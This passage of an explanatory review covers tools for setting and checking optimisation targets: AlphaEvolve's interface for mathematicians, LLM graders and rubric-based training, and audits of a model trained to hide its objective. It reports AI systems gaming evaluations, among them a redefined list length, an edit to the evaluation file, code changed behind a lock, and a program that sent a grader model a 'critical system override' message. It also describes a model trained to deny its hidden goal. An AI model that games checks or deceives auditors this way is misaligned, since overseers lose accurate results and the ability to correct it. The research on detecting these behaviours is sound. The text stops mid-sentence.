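*Keeping Designers in the Loop* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes a display that lets people change a model's objective as well as understand it. The models in the study predict whether a defendant will reoffend. One control adjusts the balance between wrongly labelling people as likely to reoffend and missing people who do. Another adjusts the balance between the total number of errors and the difference in errors between two groups, such as Black and white defendants. In the paper's example, reducing that difference from 158 errors to 21 increased the total from 1,253 to 1,651.

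The main experiment included 286 people recruited online. Those who saw no display answered 36.7% of the questions about these trade-offs correctly, compared with 55.8% for those who saw a diagram of the four possible outcomes and 65.6% for those who read the same information as text. Both gains were significant, but the difference between the two displays was not. The displays didn't significantly change how well participants thought they understood the trade-offs. Yu and colleagues also interviewed six experts with criminal justice experience, who identified the trade-offs easily.

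Participants who used a display then chose the model that best fitted their values. Their choices varied widely. For example, 21.8% chose to minimise the difference between groups, while 16.8% chose to minimise total errors. They rated the displays about 5.6 out of 7 for helping them find a suitable model. But the study doesn't show that the displays helped people correct the objective better, because there was no correct choice and no independent record of what each person wanted. People without a display didn't choose a model, so there were no choices to compare with.

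After using a display, 22.3% of participants trusted the predictions more and 25.1% trusted them less. Some trusted them more because they understood the algorithm better. One participant trusted them less after noticing that someone could adjust the controls to get almost any result they wanted.

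## The AlphaEvolve interface and eleven mathematicians

Cheng and Yu and their colleagues asked people to explore targets that researchers had built, whereas mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, have to state the target themselves. AlphaEvolve then searches, sometimes for days, for programs that score well on that target. A language model writes the programs, and some of them raise the score in ways the mathematician had not imagined. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for writing and correcting these targets, and a three-month study of 11 mathematicians who used it.

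The paper divides the work into intentmaking, which is discovering and refining what you want by trying things out on the system, and sensemaking, which is interpreting and diagnosing the results. It builds on Terry and colleagues' work on specification, but adds that people doing open-ended research usually can't describe their objective fully before they start. A mathematician may not realise she needs to rule out a certain kind of answer until AlphaEvolve returns one.

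### From a question to an evaluation function

AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. In each round, a language model rewrites some of the better ones, an evaluation function scores the new versions, and the highest scorers become the basis for later rounds. The user supplies the evaluation function, a plain-language description of the problem, and an initial program, which is usually naive. The evaluation function is the optimisation target, and AlphaEvolve can't edit it.

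Bäuerle and colleagues reproduce part of a conversation with a participant whose problem can serve as an example, though they don't follow a single experiment from start to finish. The problem involved hyperplanes, the higher-dimensional equivalent of planes, and was probably to find the smallest number that together cut every edge of a cube. An ordinary cube has 12 edges, and three planes cut them all if one runs halfway between each pair of opposite faces. Six hyperplanes placed the same way cut all 192 edges of a six-dimensional cube, 32 each, and the question is whether fewer would be enough.

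In the interface, a mathematician types a question into a chat. An assistant, itself a coding agent, drafts the problem description, the initial program, the evaluation function and code that draws each solution. Most participants gave only a short description because they expected to correct the draft. One found it easier to see what the assistant guessed than to think everything through beforehand.

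The AlphaEvolve team wrote what it had learned about good set-ups into the assistant's instructions. One lesson came from the kissing number problem, which asks how many spheres of equal size can touch a central one without overlapping. The team's experts found that AlphaEvolve did better when it wrote programs that search for an arrangement than when it had to produce one directly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports results from trying AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, mostly with this approach. A program might get 100 seconds to search, and it is scored on the best object it finds.

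A full experiment takes thousands of calls to language models, so the interface first offers a test run, which runs the initial program and the evaluation function once in a sandbox and shows the scores and the picture. If the cube program scored 6, as it should, but the picture showed uncut edges, the mathematician would know the evaluation function was faulty. The test is less likely to reveal a loophole, because nobody has optimised the initial program yet. She could look for one by editing the program to return a deliberately bad answer and checking whether it gets a bad score.

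During the test, a critique agent also checks the set-up. The agent is a language model whose instructions describe common ways earlier experiments went wrong. It summarises the experiment in plain language and warns about flaws that AlphaEvolve could exploit.

One participant described an easily overlooked flaw, in which AlphaEvolve "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". Suppose that the evaluation function in the cube problem counts hyperplanes by taking the length of the list a program returns. A program could return six hyperplanes in a special list whose length is defined as five, and get the better score without any change to the evaluation function. The mathematician could close the loophole by having the function copy the hyperplanes into an ordinary list and use the copy for every check.

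### Reading the dashboard

Once the experiment is running, a dashboard shows how many programs AlphaEvolve has generated and how many have failed. A chart plots the best score over time, and bars below it show how often AlphaEvolve has found a new best program. Users can browse the programs as a table with pictures or as a tree that shows which program came from which. They can also read a language model's summary of what the experiment has tried. Clicking a program shows its scores, its picture and the mathematical object it produced.

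Participants checked the dashboard several times on the first day and then about once a day or less. The score usually rises quickly and then levels off, so a line that is flat from the start suggests a fault. Later, participants looked at whether gains were large enough to suggest a new strategy or so small that chance or rounding error could explain them.

For example, suppose an evaluation function estimates an area by checking a million random points, and 30% of them fall inside the shape. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000,000), or about 0.0005. If AlphaEvolve produces 10,000 equally good programs and the function draws new points for each, the highest score will exceed the average by nearly four standard errors, or about 0.0018, by chance. The chart would show steady progress although the programs had not improved. The user could detect this by scoring the top program again on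 new points.

Gains of that size can be real if the evaluation is precise enough. For example, Georgiev and colleagues lowered an upper bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380927 to 0.380924. To judge a gain, users therefore need to know how precise the evaluation function is, which a score chart alone doesn't show.

The chart also can't distinguish gaming from a discovery, since both make the line go up. To tell them apart, participants relied mainly on the mathematical object and its picture. They rarely read the programs, which could be more than 1,000 lines long. A mathematician who sees six hyperplanes next to a score of 5 can spot the problem without any programming experience. The summaries of individual programs were vague, but they helped participants decide which programs to examine more closely.

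Some participants let an experiment continue after a good result, to see whether simpler solutions would appear. One participant couldn't tell whether a result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy". More results of the same kind would make luck less likely, but they wouldn't rule out gaming. A program with a false length keeps its high score however long the experiment runs, and AlphaEvolve may use it as the starting point for other programs.

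Participants also added cross-check metrics, extra scores for properties the main score could miss. One wanted to see the best score among solutions with no violations. Others already knew roughly what answer would be interesting. One participant hoping for −0.5 could see the score getting closer but didn't expect it to reach that value, and could use this to decide whether to continue.

### Partial credit for an incomplete answer

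The hyperplane experiment wasn't working, and a member of the AlphaEvolve team thought the score gave too little feedback. AlphaEvolve could easily find the obvious solution with n hyperplanes in n dimensions, or n − 1 with a hint, but after that the score didn't show whether a new idea was getting closer. The participant asked about partial scores and suggested rewarding solutions that cut most of the edges, but warned that cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting 100%. The team member proposed a high penalty for each missed edge.

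To see what the penalty does, let h be the number of hyperplanes, m the number of missed edges and c the penalty per missed edge, and have AlphaEvolve minimise

h + c × m.

In six dimensions, the obvious solution scores 6. Suppose AlphaEvolve finds five hyperplanes that miss four edges. If c is 0.1, they score 5.4 and beat the obvious solution, so the search will favour answers that don't solve the problem. If c is 6, they score 29. Cutting one more edge lowers this to 23, so AlphaEvolve still gets feedback, but no incomplete solution can score below 6.

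If the penalty is high and AlphaEvolve has already found the complete solution with six hyperplanes, every incomplete arrangement scores worse, including those that might lead to a solution with five. The mathematician could instead fix the number of hyperplanes at five and minimise the missed edges. Georgiev and colleagues did something similar for kissing numbers. They fixed the number of spheres and minimised the total overlap, which helped raise the best known number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.

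Their work also shows that partial credit helps a search move towards a solution, but also rewards progress towards one that may not exist. In another problem, they looked for infinitely long cylinders of equal radius that all touch each other. Instead of counting the pairs that touch, they penalised each pair by the square of the error in its distance. For seven cylinders, the total penalty fell to about 10⁻²³ in two hours, small enough for known methods to turn the result into a rigorous proof. For eight, it never fell below 0.003. That would look close to zero on a chart, but the researchers took it as a hint that eight is impossible.

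The dashboard could plot the partial score separately from the real one, as Knox recommends for shaped rewards. For the cube, it would show the number of missed edges next to the smallest number of hyperplanes that has cut every edge so far.

### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

Google DeepMind developed the interface over nine months with its own mathematicians and machine learning researchers, who had previously used AlphaEvolve from a command line. By the time of the study, about 150 people at the company used it each month. Bäuerle and colleagues recruited 11 faculty members and senior researchers from universities in the United States and Europe. Some rarely wrote code, while others were proficient in Python.

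Each participant had a 45-minute introduction, then three months to work on any problem. After three or four weeks, the researchers interviewed the participants. They also recorded every experiment and saved the messages from a shared channel where participants could ask the developers for help. Two researchers sorted the interviews and messages into themes. Participants ran more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each on average, and published several papers on what they found.

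Participants learned how AlphaEvolve tends to behave while they learned about their mathematical problem. The researchers compare this to calibrating a laboratory instrument. Records from one participant show short experiments on the same problem, followed by longer ones lasting several days. Others also launched an exploratory run, watched what happened and restarted with a changed set-up.

Gaming was a frequent reason for these changes. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Another said that closing the loopholes took a lot of effort. The researchers describe the critique agent as a valuable safety net that found common flaws before the search began, but gaming remained common. This is unsurprising, because the agent checks the set-up for known patterns before AlphaEvolve has written any programs to exploit it.

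These accounts are good evidence that experts caught some gaming, but they don't show how much the experts missed, because people can't report gaming they didn't notice. Bäuerle and colleagues had records of all the experiments and the programs they produced, but don't report how many experiments were gamed, how often participants caught it or how often the critique agent raised a false alarm. Their study also had no comparison group. Booth and colleagues could check each submitted reward against an exact one, but nobody had a correct evaluation function for each of these open problems.

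The developers were also studying their own system, and participants could ask them for help. In the hyperplane conversation, a team member diagnosed the sparse score, so the example doesn't show what the interface would have done without an expert's help. Participants also had no strict limits on computing, and someone who has to pay for each run may not be able to find loopholes by launching an experiment and watching it go wrong. The researchers acknowledge this, and say that many of their tools were "simple first cuts" with limited evidence that they work.

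Mathematics is probably an unusually favourable setting. If a participant had missed a gamed result, someone would probably have found the mistake when trying to prove it. Bäuerle and colleagues expect that fields where programs can't check results so easily will need better diagnostic tools.

### Loopholes in the mathematics

Georgiev and colleagues give more detail about evaluation functions that failed. Their account isn't fully independent, because Adam Zsolt Wagner worked on both papers and the mathematicians thank the interface's designers. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest. These figures measure final performance, not how often AlphaEvolve exploited an evaluation function along the way.

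Many of the loopholes arose because a program can't check a mathematical condition exactly, so it checks an approximation. In the first problem the mathematicians tried, the score depended on an integral, which a computer estimates from a finite number of points. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score. The mathematicians say they would now allow only functions made of flat steps of fixed width.

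Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians, describes another case in his blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025). The group wanted a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four others. The evaluation function counted distances as equal if they differed by less than a tiny tolerance, so AlphaEvolve put many corners in almost the same place. The version of the function in the paper divides the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so shrinking that side from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the same error count 10,000 times as much. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner is equally far from three others, but none with four.

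The moving sofa problem is to find the largest shape that can turn a corner in a corridor. An evaluation function that checked the sofa's position only at certain moments would have let it pass through a wall between those moments, so the mathematicians gave credit only for the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor at all times. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the best known sofa. Tao says designing evaluation functions like this takes a non-trivial amount of human effort.

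Exact checks can also be slow. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast function that allowed rounding errors with a slower one that used exact fractions. In another, they checked polynomials at a limited number of points during the search and at more points afterwards. The second check tests robustness, and it is practical because the user applies it only to the best polynomials from the search.

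When an evaluation function relies on a language model, a program can also raise its score by manipulating that model. A reader's comment on Tao's post quotes an example from the end of the paper, in which AlphaEvolve had to solve a logic puzzle by questioning a cheaper model. The program it developed sent the model a message saying that a "critical system override" required truthful answers, and the program got a perfect score.

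### When a score beats the known answer

The mathematicians spotted one loophole because they already knew the right answer. In a network of points, the edge density is roughly the share of pairs that are joined, and the triangle density is the share of triples in which every pair is joined. The problem is to find the lowest possible triangle density for each edge density. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for 100 networks, plotted each network's two densities as a single dot, connected the dots with straight lines and rewarded a small area under the lines.

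The true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it. For example, one network has an edge density of 1/2 and no triangles, and another has an edge density of 2/3 and a triangle density of 2/9. Halfway between them, at an edge density of 7/12, the line gives a triangle density of 0.111, but no network with that edge density can go below about 0.119. AlphaEvolve placed its points to take advantage of this, which made the area smaller than the known minimum.

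The repaired function uses only triangle densities known to be achievable from the networks. Removing edges can't create triangles, so the second network shows that a triangle density of 0.222 or less is possible at the halfway point. The function uses 0.222 there, and AlphaEvolve can lower that figure only by finding a better network. With this change, AlphaEvolve's answers converged on the correct curve.

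A mathematician can therefore check a new evaluation function by first trying it on a solved problem and looking for impossible scores. But the expected answer may itself be wrong. In a problem about polynomials, AlphaEvolve couldn't reach the score that the mathematicians expected. When they inspected its polynomials, they found that they had overlooked the consequences of their own condition that the roots must add up to zero. They then proposed two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved. An unexpected score is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show whether the program or the user made the mistake.

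### Locks and inspectors

Researchers using similar tools have found the same kinds of gaming. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart to AlphaEvolve, to write programs that decide which parts of a text a language model should keep in memory. Two of four early runs scored 95.6, exactly what the model scores when it keeps everything. The researchers inspected the programs' selections and found that they did keep everything. The evaluation function did not check that a program stayed within its memory budget.

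The researchers later discarded another program because it had changed code that was supposed to be locked. OpenEvolve didn't enforce the lock. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a test in which a system that improves the software around AI agents was deliberately run without such protection. The agent targeted the evaluation file first, and the run reported 100% on every measure. AlphaEvolve's ban on changing the evaluation function is therefore important, but the list with a false length shows that a program can exploit the function without changing it.

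*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a system that adds a check during the search. A second agent reads the code of each program that passes evaluation and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper doesn't build new programs from suspected hacks, so a program with an inflated score can't take over the population. This kind of agent could catch the false length even if nobody had anticipated it, which AlphaEvolve's critique agent can't do from the set-up alone. But its judgement is also a proxy, and if it wrongly flags a sound but unusual program, the search loses an idea that might have been useful.

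### Keeping track of changed objectives

Bäuerle and colleagues draw design recommendations from what participants did and complained about.

| Recommendation | Observation behind it |
|---|---|
| Make it cheap to try an idea and to check the answer | Participants tested ideas they would otherwise have left alone, especially if they didn't write code |
| Describe the experiment in a form that users understand and can change | Some participants rarely wrote code, and one didn't realise for some time that they could edit the set-up by hand |
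| Make it easy to restart, branch and change metrics | Participants moved from short trial runs to long ones |
| Put mathematical objects and pictures first | Participants judged solutions by these and not by the code |
| Explain the strategy behind each solution | Even vague summaries helped participants choose which programs to inspect |
| Provide tools for finding faults in metrics | Gaming was a constant problem, and participants found the automatic critique helpful |
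| Record versions and show how they are related | Participants couldn't tell their many experiments apart |
| Let users discuss ideas without changing the code | A request to update one function sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code |

The last two matter most for correcting a target. If the assistant accidentally rewrites part of the evaluation function, AlphaEvolve will optimise something the user never chose. One participant had to open each experiment to remember what was different about it, and another asked for a tree of modifications and an easier way to restore earlier versions. The dashboard already had a tree for the programs AlphaEvolve wrote, but nothing comparable for the objectives participants wrote themselves.

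A history of objectives would have to log each change and the reason for it, and also prevent misleading comparisons. In the cube example, five hyperplanes that miss four edges score 5.4 with a penalty of 0.1 and 29 with a penalty of 6, so a chart that joined the two experiments would make an unchanged solution appear to get suddenly worse. The interface could avoid this by rescoring the best earlier programs whenever the user changes the function. If she has just closed the false-length loophole, the score of the program that used it should go from 5 back to 6, while solutions that didn't use it should keep their scores.

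## Written criteria for language models that grade other models

AlphaEvolve's users score programs mostly with code, which can count hyperplanes but can't easily assess whether a summary is clear or a medical answer is sound. For tasks like these, developers often write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a language model grade outputs against it.

The rubric and the grader become an optimisation target once somebody acts on the grades. A developer may keep the prompt that gets the best grades, a program may generate many answers and show only the top one, or a training run may reward a model for high grades. The grader's mistakes then matter more than its accuracy suggests. Suppose ten of 100 answers are good, and a grader passes all ten but also nine of the 90 bad ones. It graded 91% of the answers correctly, yet nearly half of the 19 it passed are bad. Training on these grades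 would reward a model for whatever those nine bad answers have in common.

### How EvalGen chooses graders

A user therefore needs a way to check the grader. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, an early interface that compares graders with the user's own judgement.

In EvalGen, the user starts with a prompt and a batch of outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria based on the prompt, which the user can edit, delete or add to. For each criterion, she chooses whether code or a language model should check it. GPT-4 then writes several candidate graders per criterion, either Python functions or grading instructions for a language model, and EvalGen runs them on all the outputs.

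While she waits, EvalGen shows her one output at a time, and she marks it good or bad. It alternates between outputs that seem poor and outputs that seem fine according to the candidate graders, so she is likely to see some of each. When she stops, EvalGen keeps the candidate grader that best matches her grades for each criterion. She can also grade a few outputs before choosing any criteria.

### Missed faults and false failures

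EvalGen measures agreement in two ways. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that at least one grader marks as failing. The false failure rate is the share of good outputs that at least one grader marks as failing.

Suppose the librarian has a language model write short descriptions of new books. She wants them to be under 60 words, which code can check, and not to give away the plot, which needs a model grader. She marks ten descriptions herself.

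| Description | Her grade | Length grader | Plot grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad | Fail | Fail |
| 2 | Bad | Pass | Fail |
| 3 | Bad | Pass | Fail |
| 4 | Bad | Pass | Pass |
| 5 | Good | Fail | Pass |
| 6 to 10 | Good | Pass | Pass |

The graders fail three of the four bad descriptions, so coverage is 3/4, or 0.75. They also fail one of the six good ones, so the false failure rate is 1/6, or 0.17. Shankar and colleagues combine the two in a figure they call alignment, which is unrelated to the alignment score for reward functions:

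2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate).

The combined figure here is 2 × 0.75 × 0.83 / (0.75 + 0.83), or about 0.79. A grader that gave everything a failing grade would have perfect coverage but a combined figure of 0.

Description 4 is bad because it mentions a prize the book never won. Neither grader checks facts, so a prompt could produce invented prizes in every description without lowering its score.

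A single grade per output also makes it hard to judge each grader separately. The length grader's coverage is only 1/4, even if it counts words perfectly, because three of the four bad descriptions are bad for other reasons. Four of the nine people who tried EvalGen asked to grade each criterion separately.

Shankar and colleagues also tested the selection method on two sets of outputs that two of them had graded in full. EvalGen received 16 of the grades for each set. For notes extracted from doctor-patient calls, its graders rejected 33% of the bad outputs and 10% of the good ones. For product descriptions, they rejected 73% of the bad outputs and 39% of the good ones. An automatic system that chose its own criteria did equally well on the medical notes, but it rejected only 49% of the bad product descriptions and also 39% of the good ones. The bad outputs had ordinary errors, such as including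 a patient's personal details. The graders would probably reject a smaller share of bad outputs that a system had optimised to pass.

### Criteria that change during grading

In the user study, nine practitioners who had built products with language models each used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. Their task was to check a prompt that extracts well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Most started from the suggested criteria, but two graded some outputs first.

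Participants liked EvalGen as a starting point but disagreed about whether its graders matched their own grades. Their ratings of the match ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with an average of 3.8. Those who gave low ratings did so mainly because they were still unsure of their own criteria.

Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for changes people make to their grading criteria as they grade outputs. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for example, began by failing any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of the two also mentioned twice that they had marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

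Drift can change the librarian's figures even when the graders and descriptions stay the same. Suppose she marked description 3 as bad because it reveals a death, but after reading more descriptions she decides that revealing events from a book's first chapter is fine, and changes the grade to good. Coverage falls to 2/3, the false failure rate rises to 2/7, and the combined figure drops from 0.79 to 0.69.

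A developer therefore can't settle all the criteria before checking the grader against them, because people need criteria to grade but discover some of them by grading. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve similarly refined their evaluation functions through experiments. Optimisation makes this harder because it changes the outputs. A rubric based on a model's current answers can't cover faults that appear only after training on that rubric.

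Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on stable criteria with more time, because people adapted their criteria to the outputs in front of them, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs. But a 40-minute session was too short to answer the question, and only three participants either went back for another round or stopped because they were satisfied or tired.

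It is also unclear whether drift brings the criteria closer to what users want. The participants who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have expressed their goal more accurately, or they may have lowered their standards to match what the model could do. Nobody can tell which, because there was no independent record of what they wanted. A well-designed interface would keep the old version of each criterion and prompt the user to regrade earlier outputs under the new one.

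### Comparing prompts with EvalLM

EvalGen's study had no comparison group, but a slightly earlier study of a tool for improving prompts did. *EvalLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes the tool's interface, in which the user writes two prompts and a list of criteria. GPT-4 scores each pair of outputs out of 10 on every criterion, explains its scores and highlights the passages it relied on. It also reviews the criteria and suggests clarifying vague ones, merging those that overlap and splitting those that are too broad.

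Twelve people with experience writing prompts spent 35 minutes on one task with the full tool and 35 minutes on another with a version that required grading by hand. With the full tool, they evaluated an average of about 20 different outputs instead of 10, and tried 5.0 prompts instead of 8.4. They also found the work less mentally demanding with the full tool and felt more confident about evaluating outputs (6.7 out of 7, compared with 5.0). They were about equally satisfied with the final prompts they wrote with each version.

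Kim and colleagues did not have anyone else judge the final prompts, so the study doesn't show that they were better. It also didn't measure gaming, but a separate check of 194 of GPT-4's explanations gave reasons to worry about it. The grader often favoured more detailed outputs on criteria that had nothing to do with detail. It also judged that some news headlines dealt with ethical dilemmas because they contained the phrase "ethical concerns". A user who revises her prompt until its outputs score well could easily end up exploiting faults like these.

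Two participants saw a related danger and worded their prompts differently from their criteria to avoid biasing the grader. Most participants checked at least some of the grader's evaluations, especially where their prompt had lost, tied or improved. But several said they might trust the grader more than themselves, because they hadn't read the outputs in full or had judged them by feel.

### Tools that derive or refine criteria

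More recent tools are designed for criteria that will change. *MetricMate* (Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive tool for people who struggle to define their criteria. *EvalAssist* (2025) describes a website where users test and refine criteria on examples, then download code that applies them to larger datasets. Any remaining fault in a criterion affects every output in the dataset.

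*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, which derives the grading criteria from the data. A language model compares records in pairs, a program turns the comparisons into consistent scores, and Attune then works out criteria and rules that explain the scores. In the paper's main example, a clinician scores simulated patients by the severity of their injuries. She can edit a rule, correct one patient's score or change how many patients get each score, and Attune rescores the rest accordingly.

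She can also record her own scores for some patients, and Attune tracks how often its scores match them. But if she records only the cases that look wrong, she will learn little from the match rate about the others.

Chopra and colleagues tested Attune with eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation, who quickly came to trust the derived criteria. As with Cheng and colleagues' admissions displays, their trust doesn't show that they could tell sound criteria from faulty ones.

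### Rubrics as training rewards

A developer who compares a handful of prompts puts little pressure on a grader. Training puts far more on it, and according to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), rubric-based training has become standard for tasks without verifiable answers. Each prompt has its own rubric, and each criterion has a weight, which is negative if it describes something unwanted. The reward is

(weights of wanted criteria met + weights of unwanted criteria avoided) / sum of all weights,

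ignoring minus signs.

Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever. The rubric gives 5 points for naming both a lasting fever and trouble breathing as reasons to see a doctor, 3 for explaining how to prevent dehydration, and −2 for recommending antibiotics without a diagnosis. Avoiding a negative item earns its points, so the maximum is 10. An answer that mentions the lasting fever, but not trouble breathing, dehydration or antibiotics, should get 2/10, or 0.2. A lenient grader that accepts half of the first criterion gives it 7/10, or 0.7, and training on that score teaches the model that naming one of the two reasons is enough.

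*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the general problem as a sum:

grader's score = true quality + grader's biases + noise.

The biases of grader models include a preference for long answers, flattery, and answers containing claims about their own quality. Gaming the grader means that training raises the score by exploiting these biases rather than by improving the answers.

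Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They trained a small language model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong grader. Every 25 training steps, three frontier models from different companies checked the criteria that the training grader had newly credited. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three models rejected.

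| Training grader | Agreement with the three models | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 83% medical, 76% science | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92% in both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising after the three models' scores had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians, the medical model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

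Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the grader went wrong in each of 53,447 cases. In 36% of them, the grader had accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion with several parts, as in the fever example. In 35%, it had given credit for something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29%, it had accepted something related but not specific enough. The strong grader made about one seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, with nearly the same proportion of each type.

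### Correct grading and worse answers

A better grader can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues used the strong grader in medical training, then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

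The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of the weight, while those that require it to be correct or to avoid something made up 8.6%. Listing facts that an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. As training went on, the answers got longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the weights would help. They also trained only once in each setting and used models as judges, which may share some of the graders' faults.

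Criteria drift makes gaps like these likely. A doctor who writes a rubric after reading the original model's short answers has little reason to penalise padding. She would notice the padding only after the model had been trained with her rubric. If she regraded a sample of answers during training, she could add the missing criterion earlier.

Researchers have also proposed automatic defences. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random subset of the criteria at each training step, which raised the scores given by a stronger grader by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method that repairs faulty rubrics before training starts.

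Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning signal that needs no second grader. They have the model answer with the rubric in view, then compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two narrows as the model learns to write answers that meet the rubric's criteria. With the weak grader, the gap stopped narrowing or widened again at about the point where the three models' scores peaked, so a dashboard could use the signal to suggest stopping training. With the strong grader, the gap kept narrowing until training ended, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The signal therefore seems to miss faults in the rubric.

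### Would users notice?

None of these studies shows whether people who use such interfaces notice gaming. Shankar and Kim and their colleagues didn't measure it, and Chopra and colleagues' main findings concern trust, confidence and how experts steered the scores. In the training experiments, models did the checking rather than people.

The way people used EvalGen suggests that they could miss many outputs that game a grader. After choosing graders, participants looked through a table of results for all 100 tweets. Only one went through it row by row, while the others mostly looked at outputs that a grader had failed. Checking those is a good way to find false failures, but it misses gamed outputs because they pass.

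Mahmoud and colleagues' data would allow a direct test. After experts had confirmed which credits were sound and which were not, researchers could show people a mix of sound credits and credits that all three models had rejected. Half of the participants would see the grader's explanations and highlighted passages, and the other half would see only the answers and grades. To test for gaps in the rubric, participants would also need to compare answers from before and after training and say what the rubric had failed to penalise.

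## Auditors looking for a language model's undisclosed objective

Someone inspecting a finished language model often has no written rubric to consult, unlike a doctor who wrote one and can reread it when the trained model starts padding its answers. The developer may have trained the language model on scores from a reward model that had learned people's preferences imperfectly, and the language model may have learned to exploit the reward model's errors. The inspector then has to use the language model's behaviour, training data or internal activity to infer what it learned to pursue.

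In 2025, Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to favour answers that a flawed reward model was said to prefer, and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked teams of researchers to investigate it. The organisers knew the model's objective and the auditors didn't, so the exercise directly tested whether people can detect reward gaming.

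### Fifty-two invented preferences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers trained the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on text that included invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, while others could hurt users, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

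Such training might produce 47 separate habits and no common objective. The remaining preferences can test this, because the model had read about them but had not practised acting on them. If it acts on those too, it has probably learned something more general about pleasing reward models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, using a copy they built from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Training on the other preferences also made the copy act more often on five that the researchers had held back.

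One of the invented preferences is that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit a model's behaviour may come from flaws in its training. A model that pursues high scores should therefore deny what it is doing.

### Three successes and one failure

Four teams took part in the blind exercise, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. Three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth had only API access, so it could send the model messages and read the replies but not look inside, and it failed despite extensive efforts. In an interview, Marks described human teams spending "a few days" on such audits.

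This is good evidence that experts can uncover gaming in a model that denies it, but weaker evidence that access to the model's data and weights helps them do so. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. The three successful teams had both data and weights, so their results don't show how much each helped. The exercise also could not measure false alarms, because the only model audited did have a hidden objective.

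### Searching, questioning and looking inside

**Searching the training data.** An auditor can search the training data by meaning as well as by exact words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave this job to automated auditors, which are language models with investigative tools. Auditors that could search only the early training text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Those that could also search the later training data did worse, because they expected the fault to be in the later data and mostly looked there.

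The model denies having a hidden objective when auditors ask it directly. However, the researchers had trained only its assistant role to conceal the objective, so auditors could have the model write the user's next message instead, and the imagined user sometimes revealed the objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that this worked in 1.2% of samples in the original experiments. Asking the model to complete a sentence about the assistant, such as one beginning "The root cause of these behaviors is", worked in 11.4%. At those rates, an auditor would need about 250 samples with the first method, or 25 with the second, for a 95% chance of at least one revealing answer. Both methods almost always failed on the Llama copy once the researchers had trained it to resist questioning.

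**Sparse autoencoders.** When a language model processes a word, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which mean little to a reader. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few items in a large dictionary of patterns:

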